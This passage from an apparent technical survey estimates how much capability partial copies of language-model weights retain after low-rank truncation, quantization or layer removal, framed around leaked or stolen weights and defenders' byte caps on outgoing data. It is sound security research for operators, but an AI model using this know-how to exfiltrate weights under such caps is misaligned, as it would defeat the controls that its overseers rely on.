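| Start of the layer-by-layer training | Removed | Perplexity before | Perplexity after | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
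|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain truncation | 20% | about 20,000 | 7.35 | 0.31 | 0.50 |
| Whitened truncation | 20% | 7.89 | 6.89 | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| Plain truncation | 40% | about 500,000 | 10.93 | 0.30 | 0.45 |
| Whitened truncation | 40% | 13.11 | 8.35 | 0.37 | 0.44 |

After training, the plain copies matched the whitened ones in accuracy, though their perplexity stayed somewhat higher. So the leading components of a matrix are a good starting point for training, even when the copy built from them produces nonsense. This training requires the intact model's outputs at every layer, which someone with only the components doesn't have. But those outputs are activations, so an operator who has released activations for known text as well as raw components should use the figures for the trained copies.

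Developers nearly always use input data when compressing a model, so a stolen deployment copy is likely to perform better from the start than one compressed without it. Defenders can build copies of the same rank with and without input data and test both.

### Whether size protects a model

Plain truncation does much less harm to larger models in the LLaMA family. These are the preprint's figures at 20% removed:

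| Model | Plain SVD | ASVD | Whitened |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | 20,061 | 11.14 | 7.94 |
| LLaMA-13B | 946 | 6.74 | 6.61 |
| LLaMA-30B | 54 | 22.71 | 5.63 |
| LLaMA-65B | 11.27 | – | 6.58 |

(Abbasi and colleagues list the 946 under the 30B model, along with the ASVD and whitened results that the preprint gives for 13B, so they probably copied the wrong column.)

A plainly truncated copy of the 65B model predicts text about as well as ASVD's copy of the 7B model. A guard should therefore not count on larger models collapsing as the 7B model did. If the trend continues, mild plain truncation would do little harm to a frontier model, which may be many times larger. But the trend is based on only four points, all from one model family released in 2023 and all at one compression ratio. We don't know whether a 65B model survives plain truncation with 60% removed, and there are no accuracy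 scores for these plainly truncated copies.

Whitened copies improve much less with model size than plain SVD copies do. Their perplexity was 1.40 times the intact model's at 7B and 1.37 times at 30B, where the intact model scores 4.10, and the 65B copy was worse than the 30B one. The plain SVD trend may therefore mainly reflect that ignoring the inputs does less damage in a larger model. A well-made copy of a large model may be only a little better, relative to the original, than a well-made copy of a small one.

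Larger models have more of an advantage when retention is measured by accuracy rather than perplexity. With 20% removed by the method of Abbasi and colleagues, perplexity again rose by about the same factor at 7B and 30B (1.19 and 1.18). On the six tests they report for both models, accuracy fell from 0.57 to 0.53 at 7B and from 0.61 to 0.59 at 30B. After correction for chance, the 7B copy kept 82% of the original's accuracy and the 30B copy kept 93%. It would be prudent to assume that a large model retains somewhat more than 7B results suggest.

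The same percentage cut leaves a higher rank in a wider model. LLaMA-65B's matrices are twice as wide as LLaMA-7B's, so cutting a square matrix's parameters by 20% leaves about 3,277 singular values in the 65B model and 1,638 in the 7B model. A copy of fixed rank keeps a smaller share of the larger model and would presumably do worse relative to the original.

Models of similar size can also respond very differently to compression. Sinha and Fleuret applied the method of *SVD-LLM* to LLaMA-2-7B and Llama-3-8B, again removing 20%. Perplexity rose from 5.47 to 8.41 for LLaMA-2-7B and from 6.24 to 14.16 for Llama-3-8B. With 40% removed, it reached 16.47 and 76.31. Meta trained Llama 3 on far more text, so its weights may have less redundancy. If so, the trend toward longer training would partly offset the effect of the trend toward larger models, and results from 2023 models could overstate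 what a copy of a current one can do.

### Choosing and repairing the pieces

Most recent methods keep the whitening step and improve other parts of the procedure, for example by giving different matrices different ranks. *SVD-LLM V2* (2025) gives higher ranks to matrices that lose more from truncation. *Advancing SVD-based LLM Compression via Layer-Wise Error Model Search* (Thoma, Groezinger and colleagues, 2026) estimates the damage from every possible rank of every matrix, including how errors grow through later layers, and searches for the best combination. On a model with 70 billion parameters, this raised accuracy by 4.0 percentage points over a uniform cut, which suggests that uniform cuts still hurt models of that size.

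Abbasi and colleagues use gradients to estimate whether dropping each piece would raise or lower the loss on the calibration text. They then choose which pieces to drop so that the predicted rises and falls roughly cancel. At 60% removal, this rule gives a perplexity of 45.17, while always dropping the piece with the most favourable prediction gives 182,452. The predictions are reliable only for small changes, and many deletions that each look helpful add up to a large one. The cancelling rule removes more rank from the query and key matrices than a uniform cut would, and less from the feed-forward matrices. Uniform-rank results therefore understate what someone who can choose the ranks could achieve with the same number of parameters.

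Safari and Hutter leave the choice of pieces mostly alone and adjust the singular values that remain. A trained model is near a minimum of its loss, where small changes have almost no first-order effect. If δσ is the change to one matrix's singular values, the rise in loss is therefore approximately

$$\delta L \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\, \delta\sigma^\top H\, \delta\sigma$$

where H is a matrix that describes how each pair of singular values jointly affects the loss. Split the values into those kept (K) and those dropped (D). Dropping a value means changing it by minus itself, so that part of δσ is fixed, and minimizing over the rest gives

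$$\delta\sigma_K = H_{KK}^{-1} H_{KD}\, \sigma_D$$

Suppose a copy keeps one value and drops another, which was 0.6, with H_KK = H_DD = 2 and H_KD = 1. Dropping the second value alone raises the loss by 0.36. Using the formula to raise the kept value by 0.3 reduces that increase to 0.27. This repair works to the extent that the kept and dropped pieces affect the loss in related ways, and it doesn't make the copy larger.

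The effect of the repair depends heavily on the model. The table compares WikiText-2 perplexity after whitening alone and after whitening with the repair, in the version that also uses H to choose which pieces to drop.

| Parameters removed | OPT-6.7B, whitened | OPT-6.7B, repaired | LLaMA-2-7B, whitened | LLaMA-2-7B, repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10.86 | – | 5.47 | – |
| 20% | 12.05 | 12.01 | 8.38 | 8.20 |
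| 40% | 15.27 | 14.22 | 16.15 | 15.59 |
| 60% | 53.23 | 23.39 | 89.97 | 82.50 |
| 70% | 944.57 | 46.36 | 253.40 | 232.76 |
| 80% | 6,777.57 | 279.88 | 570.44 | 531.62 |

The copy of OPT-6.7B, an older Meta model, had collapsed with 70% removed, and the repair restored some of its ability to predict text. The repair made little difference on LLaMA-2-7B, where Safari and Hutter had to scale the correction down to a tenth of what the formula gives. They measured only perplexity, so we don't know whether the repaired OPT copy can answer questions.

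Estimating H requires gradients from the full model on tens of thousands of text samples. At the reported time per sample, this would take about 69 hours on one H200 GPU for LLaMA-2-7B. The holder of a low-rank copy cannot compute these gradients, for the same reason they cannot whiten. But if the maker of the file applied the repair before the leak, the holder benefits without having to compute them.

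### Accuracy on newer models

Much of this research still uses LLaMA-7B, where the best methods have improved a good deal on the 2024 preprint. Without any correction after the cut, Abbasi and colleagues report an average accuracy of 0.50 at 20% removed, 0.41 at 40% and 0.32 at 60%. They score the intact model at 0.55, against 0.52 in the preprint on the same tests, so the two sets of results aren't strictly comparable. Their copies keep about 79%, 41% and 3% of the intact model's above-chance accuracy, and the improvement over the preprint is largest for mild cuts. When they repeatedly corrected the copy with gradients and truncated it again, the copy with 60% removed reached 0.35, or about 15% of the above-chance accuracy. Other models show similar gains at 20% removed. For example, *LACE-SVD* (2026) reports a perplexity of 8.46 on Mistral-7B, compared with 10.21 in the preprint.

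Two papers from 2026 give accuracy for newer models. Sinha and Fleuret use their layer-by-layer training after whitened truncation. *SigmaScale* (Lavrinovics, Letizia and colleagues, 2026) replaces the matrix S with row and column scaling factors learned by gradient descent, then retrains the copy on Alpaca, a set of instructions with answers. It also retrains the copies made by competing methods. The table shows the copy with the best average accuracy for each model and ratio.

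| Model | Removed | Method | Perplexity (intact) | Accuracy (intact) | Chance-corrected retention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 20% | *AA-SVD* | 9.58 (6.24) | 50% (60%) | 65% |
| Llama-3-8B | 40% | *AA-SVD* | 13.66 (6.24) | 41% (60%) | 34% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 20% | *AA-SVD* | 8.53 (6.84) | 53% (60%) | 76% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 40% | *AA-SVD* | 11.00 (6.84) | 44% (60%) | 44% |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 10% | *SigmaScale* | 8.95 (7.21) | 70.1% (72.4%) | 94% |
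| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 25% | *SigmaScale*, distilled | 17.90 (7.21) | 60.2% (72.4%) | 67% |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 50% | *SVD-LLM*, retrained | 39.83 (7.21) | 44.4% (72.4%) | 25% |
| Qwen3-8B | 10% | *SigmaScale* | 10.89 (9.72) | 66.5% (69.5%) | 92% |
| Qwen3-8B | 25% | *SVD-LLM*, retrained | 13.64 (9.72) | 62.9% (69.5%) | 81% |
| Qwen3-8B | 50% | *SVD-LLM*, retrained | 21.84 (9.72) | 53.8% (69.5%) | 54% |

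The averages in the last six rows are calculated from five separate test scores, and guessing would average 35% on those tests. The first four rows use the same seven tests as before. Every copy in these rows had some training after the cut, so none of the rows describes a bare copy. For whitening alone with 40% removed, Sinha and Fleuret report scores of 32% for Llama-3-8B and 33% for Qwen2.5-7B, both close to guessing.

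The Qwen models held up better than the Llama models at every ratio except the lightest, and by a wide margin at 50% removed. This may be partly because Qwen3-8B started out worse on some of these tests. Perplexity does not reliably predict the ranking. At 25% removed, ASVD's retrained copy of Llama 3.1 had the lowest perplexity, 13.67, but scored lower on all five tests than the *SigmaScale* copy, which had a perplexity of 17.90.

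These copies look much weaker when compared with freely available models. Sinha and Fleuret ran the intact 1-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on the same seven tests, and it scored 48%. The 8-billion-parameter copy with 40% removed scored only 41%, even though it had several times as many parameters and had been trained layer by layer. The copy with 20% removed scored 50%, below the 55% of the intact LLaMA-2-7B, an older and slightly smaller model. A low-rank copy cut this deeply is therefore useful only if the original model is well ahead of those available to download.

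All of these tests let the model choose among given answers. Lavrinovics and colleagues say they did not examine longer texts or code, and the other tables don't cover them either. Low-rank copies may well lose more on written answers than on multiple choice, as the Llama model did when Shrestha and colleagues removed layers from it. It is reasonable to treat the retention figures above as upper limits for written work until someone measures it.

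### Rank against precision

Rounding the weights to fewer bits, known as quantization, does much less damage than dropping singular values for the same reduction in size. LLaMA-7B takes about 13.5 GB in the usual 16-bit format. *SVD-LLM* reports that GPTQ, a rounding method from 2022, reduces it to 3.9 GB with 4-bit weights and raises perplexity only from 5.68 to 6.21. To reach that size in 16 bits, a low-rank copy would have to lose between 70% and 80% of its parameters. The whitened copies have a perplexity of 185 with 70% removed and 819 with 80% removed.

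| Copy of LLaMA-7B | Approximate share of original bytes | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| 16-bit, 60% removed (Abbasi and colleagues) | 40% | 45.17 |
| 8-bit, 20% removed (Abbasi and colleagues) | 40% | 6.73 |
| 16-bit, 70% removed (*SVD-LLM*) | 30% | 185 |
| 4-bit, nothing removed | 29% | 6.21 |
| 3-bit, nothing removed | 21% | 16.28 |
| 4-bit and low-rank (*SVD-LLM*) | 16% | 13.29 |

The first two rows compare the same truncation method at equal size. Halving the bits per parameter makes room for twice as many parameters, which helps far more than the lost precision hurts. But rounding has a limit. Going from 4 bits to 3 with GPTQ more than doubled perplexity, and a 4-bit copy with reduced rank was both smaller and better than the 3-bit one. At very small sizes, the best copy therefore combines rounding with reduced rank.

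A cap on outgoing bytes therefore allows more capability through than tables of low-rank results suggest. A 16-bit low-rank copy small enough to fit under a limit of 30% of the 16-bit file size would not be much use, but a nearly undamaged 4-bit copy of this model would also fit. Anyone setting such a cap should assume that the copy will use the more efficient format. If a 16-bit low-rank copy has already leaked, its holder cannot recover the missing pieces by reducing the file's precision, so estimates of its capability should be based on its rank and how its maker chose which pieces to keep.

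## Why removing singular components sometimes improves answers

Cutting the rank of every matrix makes a language model less capable, even if the weights are whitened first. Sharma, Ash and Misra reported an apparent exception in *The Truth is in There* (2023). With their method, layer-selective rank reduction (LASER), they cut a single matrix to as little as 1% of its rank, and the model answered some kinds of question better than before. The details of their experiments don't support the conclusion that language models are low-rank and that a very thin copy could therefore be as good as the original.

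### The procedure

A LASER cut has three settings: the type of matrix, the layer, and the share of the maximum rank to keep. It truncates the chosen matrix without whitening or retraining and leaves all the other matrices unchanged.

No formula gives the best settings, so Sharma and colleagues searched for them separately for each model and task. They tried many cuts on 20% of the labelled questions, kept the cut with the highest accuracy, then measured its accuracy on the other 80%. Most of their searches covered only the two feed-forward matrices in each layer. Even so, trying the nine ranks used in later replications would give 504 candidates for GPT-J, which has 28 layers. The search also requires correct answers for every new task. Sharma and colleagues wrote in the preprint's abstract that LASER required no additional data, but in the version they published at ICLR 2024 they wrote "minimal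 additional parameters and data".

### The gains and what they cost

Sharma and colleagues used eight datasets to test three models: RoBERTa (a small model that fills in masked words), GPT-J (6 billion parameters) and Llama 2 (7 billion parameters). The table gives accuracy in percent for the two larger models. Layers are numbered from 0, so the last layer is 27 in GPT-J and 31 in Llama 2.

| Dataset and task | Possible answers | GPT-J | Layer, rank kept | Llama 2 | Layer, rank kept |
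|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CounterFact, recalling facts | open | 13.1 → 24.0 | 27, 1% | 35.6 → 37.6 | 28, 5% |
| WikidataQA, recalling facts | open | 51.8 → 65.9 | 27, 1% | 59.5 → 62.0 | 27, 1% |
| HotPotQA, multi-step questions | open | 19.6 → 19.5 | 27, 10% | 16.5 → 17.2 | 27, 20% |
| FEVER, checking claims | 2 | 50.2 → 56.2 | 24, 1% | 59.3 → 64.5 | 30, 20% |
| Bios Gender, from a biography | 2 | 70.9 → 97.5 | 14, 1% | 75.5 → 88.4 | 24, 1% |
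| Bios Profession, from a biography | 8 | 75.6 → 82.1 | 18, 1% | 85.0 → 86.7 | 30, 40% |
| TruthfulQA, common falsehoods | 2 | 54.9 → 55.6 | 7, 80% | 50.5 → 56.2 | 30, 5% |
| Epistemic Reasoning, who knows what | 2 | 37.1 → 38.3 | 26, 1% | 44.8 → 63.4 | 28, 1% |

Accuracy rose in 22 of the 24 combinations of model and dataset, by an average of 8.2 points for GPT-J, 6.2 for Llama 2 and 3.3 for RoBERTa. The gains were very uneven. HotPotQA allows the longest answers, up to 15 tokens for the two larger models, and every model's score on it changed by less than one point. Outside language, a small transformer that plays the puzzle game Sokoban solved 53% of its levels after some of its singular components were removed, up from 50.7%.

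The effect also depended on which matrices were cut. On CounterFact, GPT-J's attention matrices could be cut deeply without much harm, but with little gain. Cutting the feed-forward matrices did harm in the early layers and began to help around layer 20. Most of the best cuts in the table are to feed-forward input matrices in late layers, although the largest gain came from a middle layer of GPT-J. RoBERTa could be cut much less, and its best cut kept between 40% and 90% of the rank on seven of the eight datasets. Where cutting helped, accuracy typically rose as more components were removed and then fell again. For GPT-J on CounterFact, it fell when 99.95% of the components were gone.

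GPT-J became slightly worse at predicting text in general. On the Pile, its training dataset, perplexity rose from 4.8 to 5.0 after cuts to input matrices and to 4.9 after cuts to output matrices.

Even on the tasks themselves, the loss (the average negative log-probability of the right answer) rose in six of the 24 combinations. One of these was GPT-J on Bios Gender, which had the largest accuracy gain. Its loss rose from 3.86 to 4.20, which means the typical probability of the right label fell from 2.1% to 1.5%. Accuracy on this task depends only on which of the two labels is more probable. The cut made the right label the more probable one far more often, but made GPT-J less likely to write it when its output wasn't limited to the two labels.

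### What the removed components encoded

Sharma and colleagues looked for an explanation by testing GPT-J on CounterFact. They chose GPT-J because its training text, the Pile, is public, and counted how often the Pile mentions the subject of each question together with the answer. The questions that GPT-J got right only after the cut were mostly about facts that occur rarely in the Pile. The cut also made GPT-J more consistent on questions it could already answer, raising the share for which it got every paraphrase right by about 25 percentage points.

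On questions it got right only after the cut, GPT-J had often answered with a very common word such as "the" or "of". To see what the small components contributed, the researchers kept them and dropped the large ones instead. The model then gave either common words or a wrong answer of the right kind, such as the wrong language when the question asked for someone's mother tongue.

They suggest from this that the matrix encodes several conflicting answers, with the large components pushing the output toward the right answer and the small ones pushing it toward others, so that the full matrix produces a generic compromise. Removing the small components would then reduce noise. They offer this as a hypothesis and do not explain why wrong answers should collect in the small components during training.

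Some independent work supports this explanation. *Distributional Associations vs In-Context Reasoning* (2024) proposes that feed-forward layers learn which words commonly follow which, so that after "in" they favour a generic word like "the". Trimming these layers lets the model give an answer it has inferred from the context instead. Denoising by SVD also has a precedent in image classifiers. *Boundary between noise and information applied to filtering neural network weight matrices* (2022) tested networks trained with some deliberately wrong labels. The large singular values encoded the real rule, while intermediate ones helped the network memorize the wrong labels, so removing the intermediate ones could improve accuracy on new images.

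Two other results in the LASER paper suggest that low rank may not be essential to the improvement. Setting the smallest individual weights of late feed-forward matrices to zero, without using SVD, improved GPT-J's accuracy on CounterFact in a similar way. Removing the layer completely could also be better than keeping its matrix whole, though not as good as using the low-rank version. Perhaps these layers push GPT-J toward generic words, and weakening them in almost any way helps on this kind of question.

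The scoring may have inflated the gain on CounterFact as well. GPT-J had to give the answer as its first token, so a reply that began with "the" counted as wrong even if the right name would have come next. Llama 2, which could generate up to ten tokens, gained only 2 points. But the one-token limit can't be the whole explanation, because GPT-J gained 14 points on WikidataQA, where it could also use ten tokens.

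### Why the result does not make language models low-rank

A single LASER cut removes very little of the model. *Low-Rank Tensor Approximation of Weights in Large Language Models* (2026), which extends LASER from matrices to three-dimensional arrays of weights, gives the size of GPT-J's feed-forward matrices as 16,384 × 4,096. One such matrix holds about 67 million numbers. Keeping 1% of its rank means keeping 40 pieces, which take

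$$40 \times (16{,}384 + 4{,}096) \approx 0.8 \text{ million}$$

numbers. The cut therefore removes about 66 million of GPT-J's 6 billion parameters, or 1.1%. For a feed-forward matrix in Llama 2, the same calculation gives 0.7%.

Some of the best cuts save no space. In GPT-J and RoBERTa, feed-forward matrices are four times as long as they are wide, so replacing one with two factors saves space only if the rank is below 80% of the maximum. Three of RoBERTa's eight best cuts kept 80% or 90% of the maximum rank, so their factors contain about as many numbers as the original matrix, or more.

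The matrices were not low-rank to begin with. Sharma and colleagues found that the effective rank of the GPT-J matrices that benefited from cutting was far higher than the rank at which the model still improved, so the cuts removed directions that the matrices did use. Those directions were unhelpful for one task, but the higher perplexity on the Pile suggests that they were useful elsewhere. The best layer to cut also changed from task to task, so a cut chosen for one task may well harm another.

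The gains disappear when components are removed from the whole model. *Low-Rank Compression of Language Models via Differentiable Rank Selection* (2025) reports that removing 10% of the parameters of Llama-3-8B, at the same rate in every matrix, lowered its MMLU score from 62.1% to 37.6%, leaving about a third of its above-chance accuracy.

Staats and colleagues suggest that LASER avoids the damage they saw in BERT because Sharma and colleagues did not fine-tune their models further before removing singular components. That may be part of the explanation, but Staats and colleagues, unlike LASER, also removed a tenth of the singular values from nearly every matrix at once. This difference alone could account for much of the conflict between the results.

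LASER's results are useful for judging a leak in which the copy is complete except for parts of a few matrices. A copy of GPT-J missing only the smallest 99% of the components in one late feed-forward matrix would have only slightly higher perplexity than the original, and might be better at some tasks, so withholding those components would protect almost nothing. LASER's results are not evidence that a copy would retain much capability if every matrix had lost most of its rank.

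### Replications and successors

Later work has mainly tried to make the search cheaper. In *Compress to Impress* (2025), Sreeram, Maalouf and colleagues, a group that includes Sharma, use gradients to decide which matrices are worth testing. In a matrix W, changing the singular value of the piece σᵢuᵢvᵢᵀ by a small amount changes W by that amount times uᵢvᵢᵀ. If G is the gradient of the loss L with respect to W, then

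$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial \sigma_i} = u_i^\top G v_i$$

One backward pass on 100 examples is enough to compute the derivative of the loss with respect to every matrix's singular values. The derivatives for each matrix's twenty smallest singular values are used to make a shortlist, and only the shortlisted matrices are tested. With a full search, splitting each matrix into blocks of rows and truncating each block separately raised GPT-J's average gain from 8.2 to 11.9 points. The quick version, which uses 100 examples throughout, gained 9.2 points and was 52 times as fast as the original search.

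Sreeram and colleagues argue that 100 examples are enough because the cut mostly adapts the model to the format of the questions, which is the same in every example. If so, LASER makes existing knowledge easier to elicit with one particular prompt, without adding knowledge or reasoning ability. Someone with the weights might achieve much the same with a better prompt or a little fine-tuning.

The results also show that the search can be unstable. On Bios Gender, GPT-J reached 97.5% with the original search but only 81.0% when the search used gradients to select candidates. On Epistemic Reasoning, it scored 38.3% when the search used the first 20% of the data and 62.6% when it used 100 random examples from that 20%.

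The most recent successor, *Efficient LLM Adaptation with Forward-Only Passes* (Huang, Balashankar and Aminifar, 2026), uses no gradients. Its method measures how similar in direction a matrix's outputs are for different tokens, then shortlists the matrices whose smallest components scatter those directions most. GPT-J gained 11.3 points on average, and the search was about 37 times as fast as the original. Some of the best cuts were in quite different places from the original ones. On FEVER, a cut in layer 10 gave 58.4%, compared with 56.2% for the original cut in layer 24, so the preference for late layers is weaker than it first appeared.

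Huang and colleagues also reran the original method on RoBERTa. Seven of the eight scores were within a point of the published ones, including TruthfulQA, where the cut model scored 55.7%, slightly below the uncut model's 56.2%. The eighth, on Epistemic Reasoning, was 37.3% instead of the published 41.8%. The uncut model scores 37.1%, so the rerun reproduced almost none of the published gain.

They then tried seven other models with up to 57 billion parameters, including Gemma 4 from 2026. With the original LASER search, accuracy rose by an average of 13.5 points. This is limited evidence that the effect is general, because the comparison uses only the Epistemic Reasoning dataset, and much of the gain there may come from models switching from one default answer to the other. Uncut GPT-J and uncut RoBERTa both score exactly 37.1%, which is unlikely for such different models unless both give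 the same label to nearly every question. A model that always gave the other label would score 62.9%. GPT-J reached 62.8% with the method of Huang and colleagues, and the seven other models ended between 58.3% and 63.4% with LASER. A breakdown of the answers by label could confirm or rule out this explanation.

This objection doesn't apply to the gains on CounterFact and WikidataQA, because those datasets have open-ended answers. However, Huang and colleagues tested only one of the seven models, Llama 2, on the other datasets. There is little evidence on open-ended questions for newer models. The project's web page, *LASER*, mentions a gain of 5 to 6 points on CounterFact for Phi-1.5, a small model from 2023, and notes that such cuts don't always help.

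## Estimating what a subset of layers or experts can do

In the LASER experiments, GPT-J sometimes answered factual questions better with a whole late layer missing. Other researchers have removed a quarter or even half of a model's layers. The smaller models often keep nearly all of their score on exam questions up to some number of missing layers, then fall to the level of random guessing after a few more are removed. Performance on mathematics and on predicting ordinary text tends to get worse as soon as any layers are removed.

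### Why a model can skip a layer

If $x^{(\ell)}$ is the vector that enters layer ℓ and $f_\ell$ is what the layer computes, a model with L layers ends with

$$x^{(L)} = x^{(0)} + \sum_{\ell=0}^{L-1} f_\ell\left(x^{(\ell)}\right)$$

Each layer computes its term of this sum from the sum so far, so deleting a layer removes its term and also changes the input of every later layer. If the terms were independent, losing one of 80 would hardly matter. Gromov, Tirumala and colleagues (2024) reason in *The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers* that the damage should be small if the missing layers barely change the vector, and smaller for deep layers than for shallow ones because fewer layers come after them.

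Deep layers change the vector less, partly because of pre-norm, a design most current models share. Each layer first rescales its input to a standard size, so its output is about equally large at every depth, but the running vector grows as layers add to it. *ShortGPT* (Men, Xu and colleagues, 2024) shows that in a newly initialized model, the running vector's length grows roughly with the square root of the depth. Suppose each layer adds a vector of length 1 at right angles to the running vector. When the running vector has length 1, this turns it by 45 degrees. When its length is √30, about 5.5, the same addition turns it by only about 10 degrees. Trained models show the same trend.

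Both papers measure how far the vector turns and remove the layers that turn it least. Block Influence, the score in *ShortGPT*, is one minus the cosine of the angle between a layer's input and its output, averaged over all the tokens of a calibration text:

$$\text{BI}_\ell = 1 - \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{x^{(\ell)}\cdot x^{(\ell+1)}}{\|x^{(\ell)}\|\,\|x^{(\ell+1)}\|}\right]$$

Gromov and colleagues use angular distance, which covers a block of n consecutive layers and looks only at the last token of each text:

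$$d = \frac{1}{\pi}\arccos\left(\frac{x^{(\ell)}\cdot x^{(\ell+n)}}{\|x^{(\ell)}\|\,\|x^{(\ell+n)}\|}\right)$$

The angular distance is 0 for vectors that point the same way, 0.5 for vectors at right angles and 1 for opposite ones. In the example above, the 45-degree turn gives a Block Influence of 0.29 and an angular distance of 0.25, and the 10-degree turn gives 0.016 and 0.06. Computing these scores requires the layers themselves, so a holder can't use them to find out how important the missing layers were. A guard can compute the scores, and can also delete the layers and test what is left.

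*Garbage Attention in Large Language Models* (2026) links the redundancy of deep layers to their attention heads, which work in parallel inside the attention part. Many heads in deep layers attend mostly to the marker at the start of the text, and deleting such heads left accuracy almost unchanged. The pattern in the first layers varied between models.

### Where accuracy collapses

Gromov and colleagues (ICLR 2025) tested seven models with 2.7 to 70 billion parameters and 32 to 80 layers. For each number of layers n, they removed the block of n consecutive layers with the smallest angular distance. They then trained adapters on 164 or 328 million tokens of web text from C4. They kept the frozen weights in 4-bit form, so each experiment fitted on one 40 GB GPU.

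Scores on MMLU, the exam questions with four options, stayed nearly flat and then fell abruptly to 25%, the level of guessing.

| Models | Share of layers removed when MMLU collapses |
|---|---|
| Llama-2 family | 45–55% |
| Mistral-7B | about 35% |
| Phi-2 (2.7B) | about 25% |
| Qwen family (first generation) | about 20% |

Llama-2-70B could therefore lose up to about 40 of its 80 layers and still score nearly as well as the full model on this test. Retraining raised scores slightly before the collapse and allowed slightly more layers to be removed before it occurred. For a holder who can't retrain, the thresholds should be only a little below those in the table, provided the missing layers are the ones Gromov and colleagues would have removed.

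Without retraining, the loss on ordinary text jumps to the level of uniform guessing at about the point where MMLU accuracy collapses. After retraining, the loss rises slowly and smoothly through that point, and in Llama-2-70B it continues to do so until at least 80% of the layers are gone. A retrained copy missing 60% of its layers can therefore predict web text almost as well as the original while doing no better than guessing on MMLU, so loss or perplexity alone would not reveal the collapse.

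MMLU can mislead in the opposite direction. On Llama-2-70B, Gromov and colleagues also measured HellaSwag and GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems that the model solves in writing. Both scores fell as soon as any layers were removed. The researchers suggest that shallow layers store most of the knowledge and deeper ones carry out more complicated computations such as reasoning. Another possible explanation is that errors build up over a long answer. To test this, they had the model write out its reasoning before answering MMLU questions, and the score again stayed flat over a range of cuts. This is only weak evidence against a build-up of errors, because the intact model scored about 43% this way, against 69% when answering directly. But HellaSwag involves no writing, so the length of the answer can't be the whole explanation.

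Men and colleagues removed the layers with the lowest Block Influence (nine of 32 in Llama-2-7B and ten of 40 in Llama-2-13B) and did not retrain the models. The retention figures below are calculated from their scores. XSum tests how well a model summarizes a news article in one sentence.

| Test | Llama-2-7B, 27% removed | Chance-corrected retention | Llama-2-13B, 25% removed | Chance-corrected retention |
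|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 45.4 → 44.0 | 93% | 55.0 → 54.7 | 99% |
| HellaSwag | 71.3 → 53.0 | 61% | 74.8 → 66.6 | 84% |
| PIQA (physical common sense) | 77.9 → 66.4 | 59% | 79.7 → 73.5 | 79% |
| XSum | 19.4 → 0.7 | 3% | 23.5 → 17.6 | 75% |

Men and colleagues report an average retention of 86% for the 7B copy, but it can no longer summarize an article. The 13B copy retained more of its performance on every test in the table.

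Llama-2 copies with missing layers fail in almost the opposite way to low-rank copies. When Dewage and colleagues deleted small singular values from LLaMA-2-7B's attention matrices, MMLU scores fell far more than HellaSwag scores. Removing nine layers had the reverse effect. Using a test set suited to one kind of copy can therefore lead to a large overestimate of what the other can do.

Rounding the weights of a model with missing layers does little further damage, at least on MMLU. With nine layers removed and the rest stored in 4-bit form, Llama-2-7B scored 41 or 42, depending on which step came first. This copy is about a fifth of the original's size in bytes. In a separate test on an already rounded Llama-2-7B, removing nine layers raised perplexity from 8.0 to 40.8, but the MMLU score stayed at 43.

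### How the choice of layers changes the result

In *Pruning as a Cooperative Game*, Ding, Tong and colleagues (2026) compare several ways of choosing which layers to remove. They point out that a layer's importance depends on which others are present. In one of their tests, layer 27 was the best single layer to remove and layer 10 the second best, but the best pair to remove was 10 and 11. Their own method scores each layer by its Shapley value, a measure from game theory, which here is the layer's average effect on the model's performance over many different sets of other layers. Testing every set would take far too long, so they measured performance for a sample of sets and trained a small network to predict it for the rest.

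The table gives WikiText-2 perplexity for two 32-layer models without retraining. It also gives MMLU scores for Llama-2-7B, which scores 41.8% when intact. Perplexity depends on evaluation details such as passage length, so these perplexities are comparable with one another but not with those for low-rank copies.

| Layers removed | Llama-2-7B, Block Influence | Llama-2-7B, Shapley | MMLU, Block Influence | MMLU, Shapley | Llama-3-8B, Block Influence | Llama-3-8B, Shapley |
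|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 16.7 | 14.7 | 35.1% | 36.6% | 23.9 | 18.6 |
| 6 | 36.4 | 18.9 | 25.9% | 29.6% | 84.6 | 25.4 |
| 9 | 82.0 | 24.6 | 38.1% | 27.3% | 2,550 | 45.3 |
| 12 | 158 | 38.1 | 33.3% | 23.7% | 15,139 | 305 |

A copy of Llama-3-8B with nine layers missing can have a perplexity of 45 or 2,550, so the number of missing layers is as poor a guide to a copy's condition as the rank of a low-rank copy. Llama-3-8B also deteriorated faster than the older Llama-2-7B, as it did under low-rank compression. The Shapley method wasn't always best. With 12 layers removed from Llama-3-8B, a simpler method called SLEB, which repeatedly drops the layer whose loss raises perplexity least, did better, reaching a perplexity of 127.

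Lower perplexity did not mean a better MMLU score. With nine layers removed from Llama-2-7B, a copy with a perplexity of 82 scored 38.1%, while another with a perplexity of 24.6 scored 27.3%, barely above guessing. Scores also did not fall steadily as more layers were removed. When Block Influence was used to choose the layers to remove, the copy missing six layers scored close to guessing, but the copy missing nine scored 12 points higher. A guard who finds one subset of layers useless therefore can't assume that every smaller subset is useless too.

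Removing one continuous block of layers leaves a single break to repair. *The Structural Scalpel* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses gradients to choose where the block starts, then retrains only the two layers on either side of the gap, on about 50,000 instructions with answers. With a quarter of the layers removed, average accuracy on seven multiple-choice tests fell from 56.8% to 50.2% for Llama-2-7B and from 61.2% to 56.8% for Llama-2-13B. Guessing would average about 32% on these tests, so the 7B copy kept 73% of the original model's above-chance accuracy and the 13B copy kept 85%.

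Llama-3-70B, the largest model that Lu and colleagues tested, held up best. It kept 95% of its average score with 20% of its layers removed and 91% with 30% removed, without correction for guessing. (The comparison between methods is unreliable for this model, because most of the figures for competing methods are identical to those in the table for an 8B model.) Together with the results of Gromov and colleagues and of Men and colleagues, this suggests that large Llama models can spare a greater share of their layers than small ones. However, all these tests are multiple-choice, and removing layers may harm written answers more.

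### Why the collapse is sudden

A newer explanation is based on the depth at which a model's answer is settled. *Understanding Performance Collapse in Layer-Pruned Large Language Models via Decision Representation Transitions* (Shi, Liu and colleagues, 2026) scores the answer options after each layer as if the model ended there, by applying the model's final rescaling step to the layer's output vector and multiplying by the output matrix. The decision margin is the right option's score minus the highest score of any wrong option, averaged over all the multiple-choice questions.

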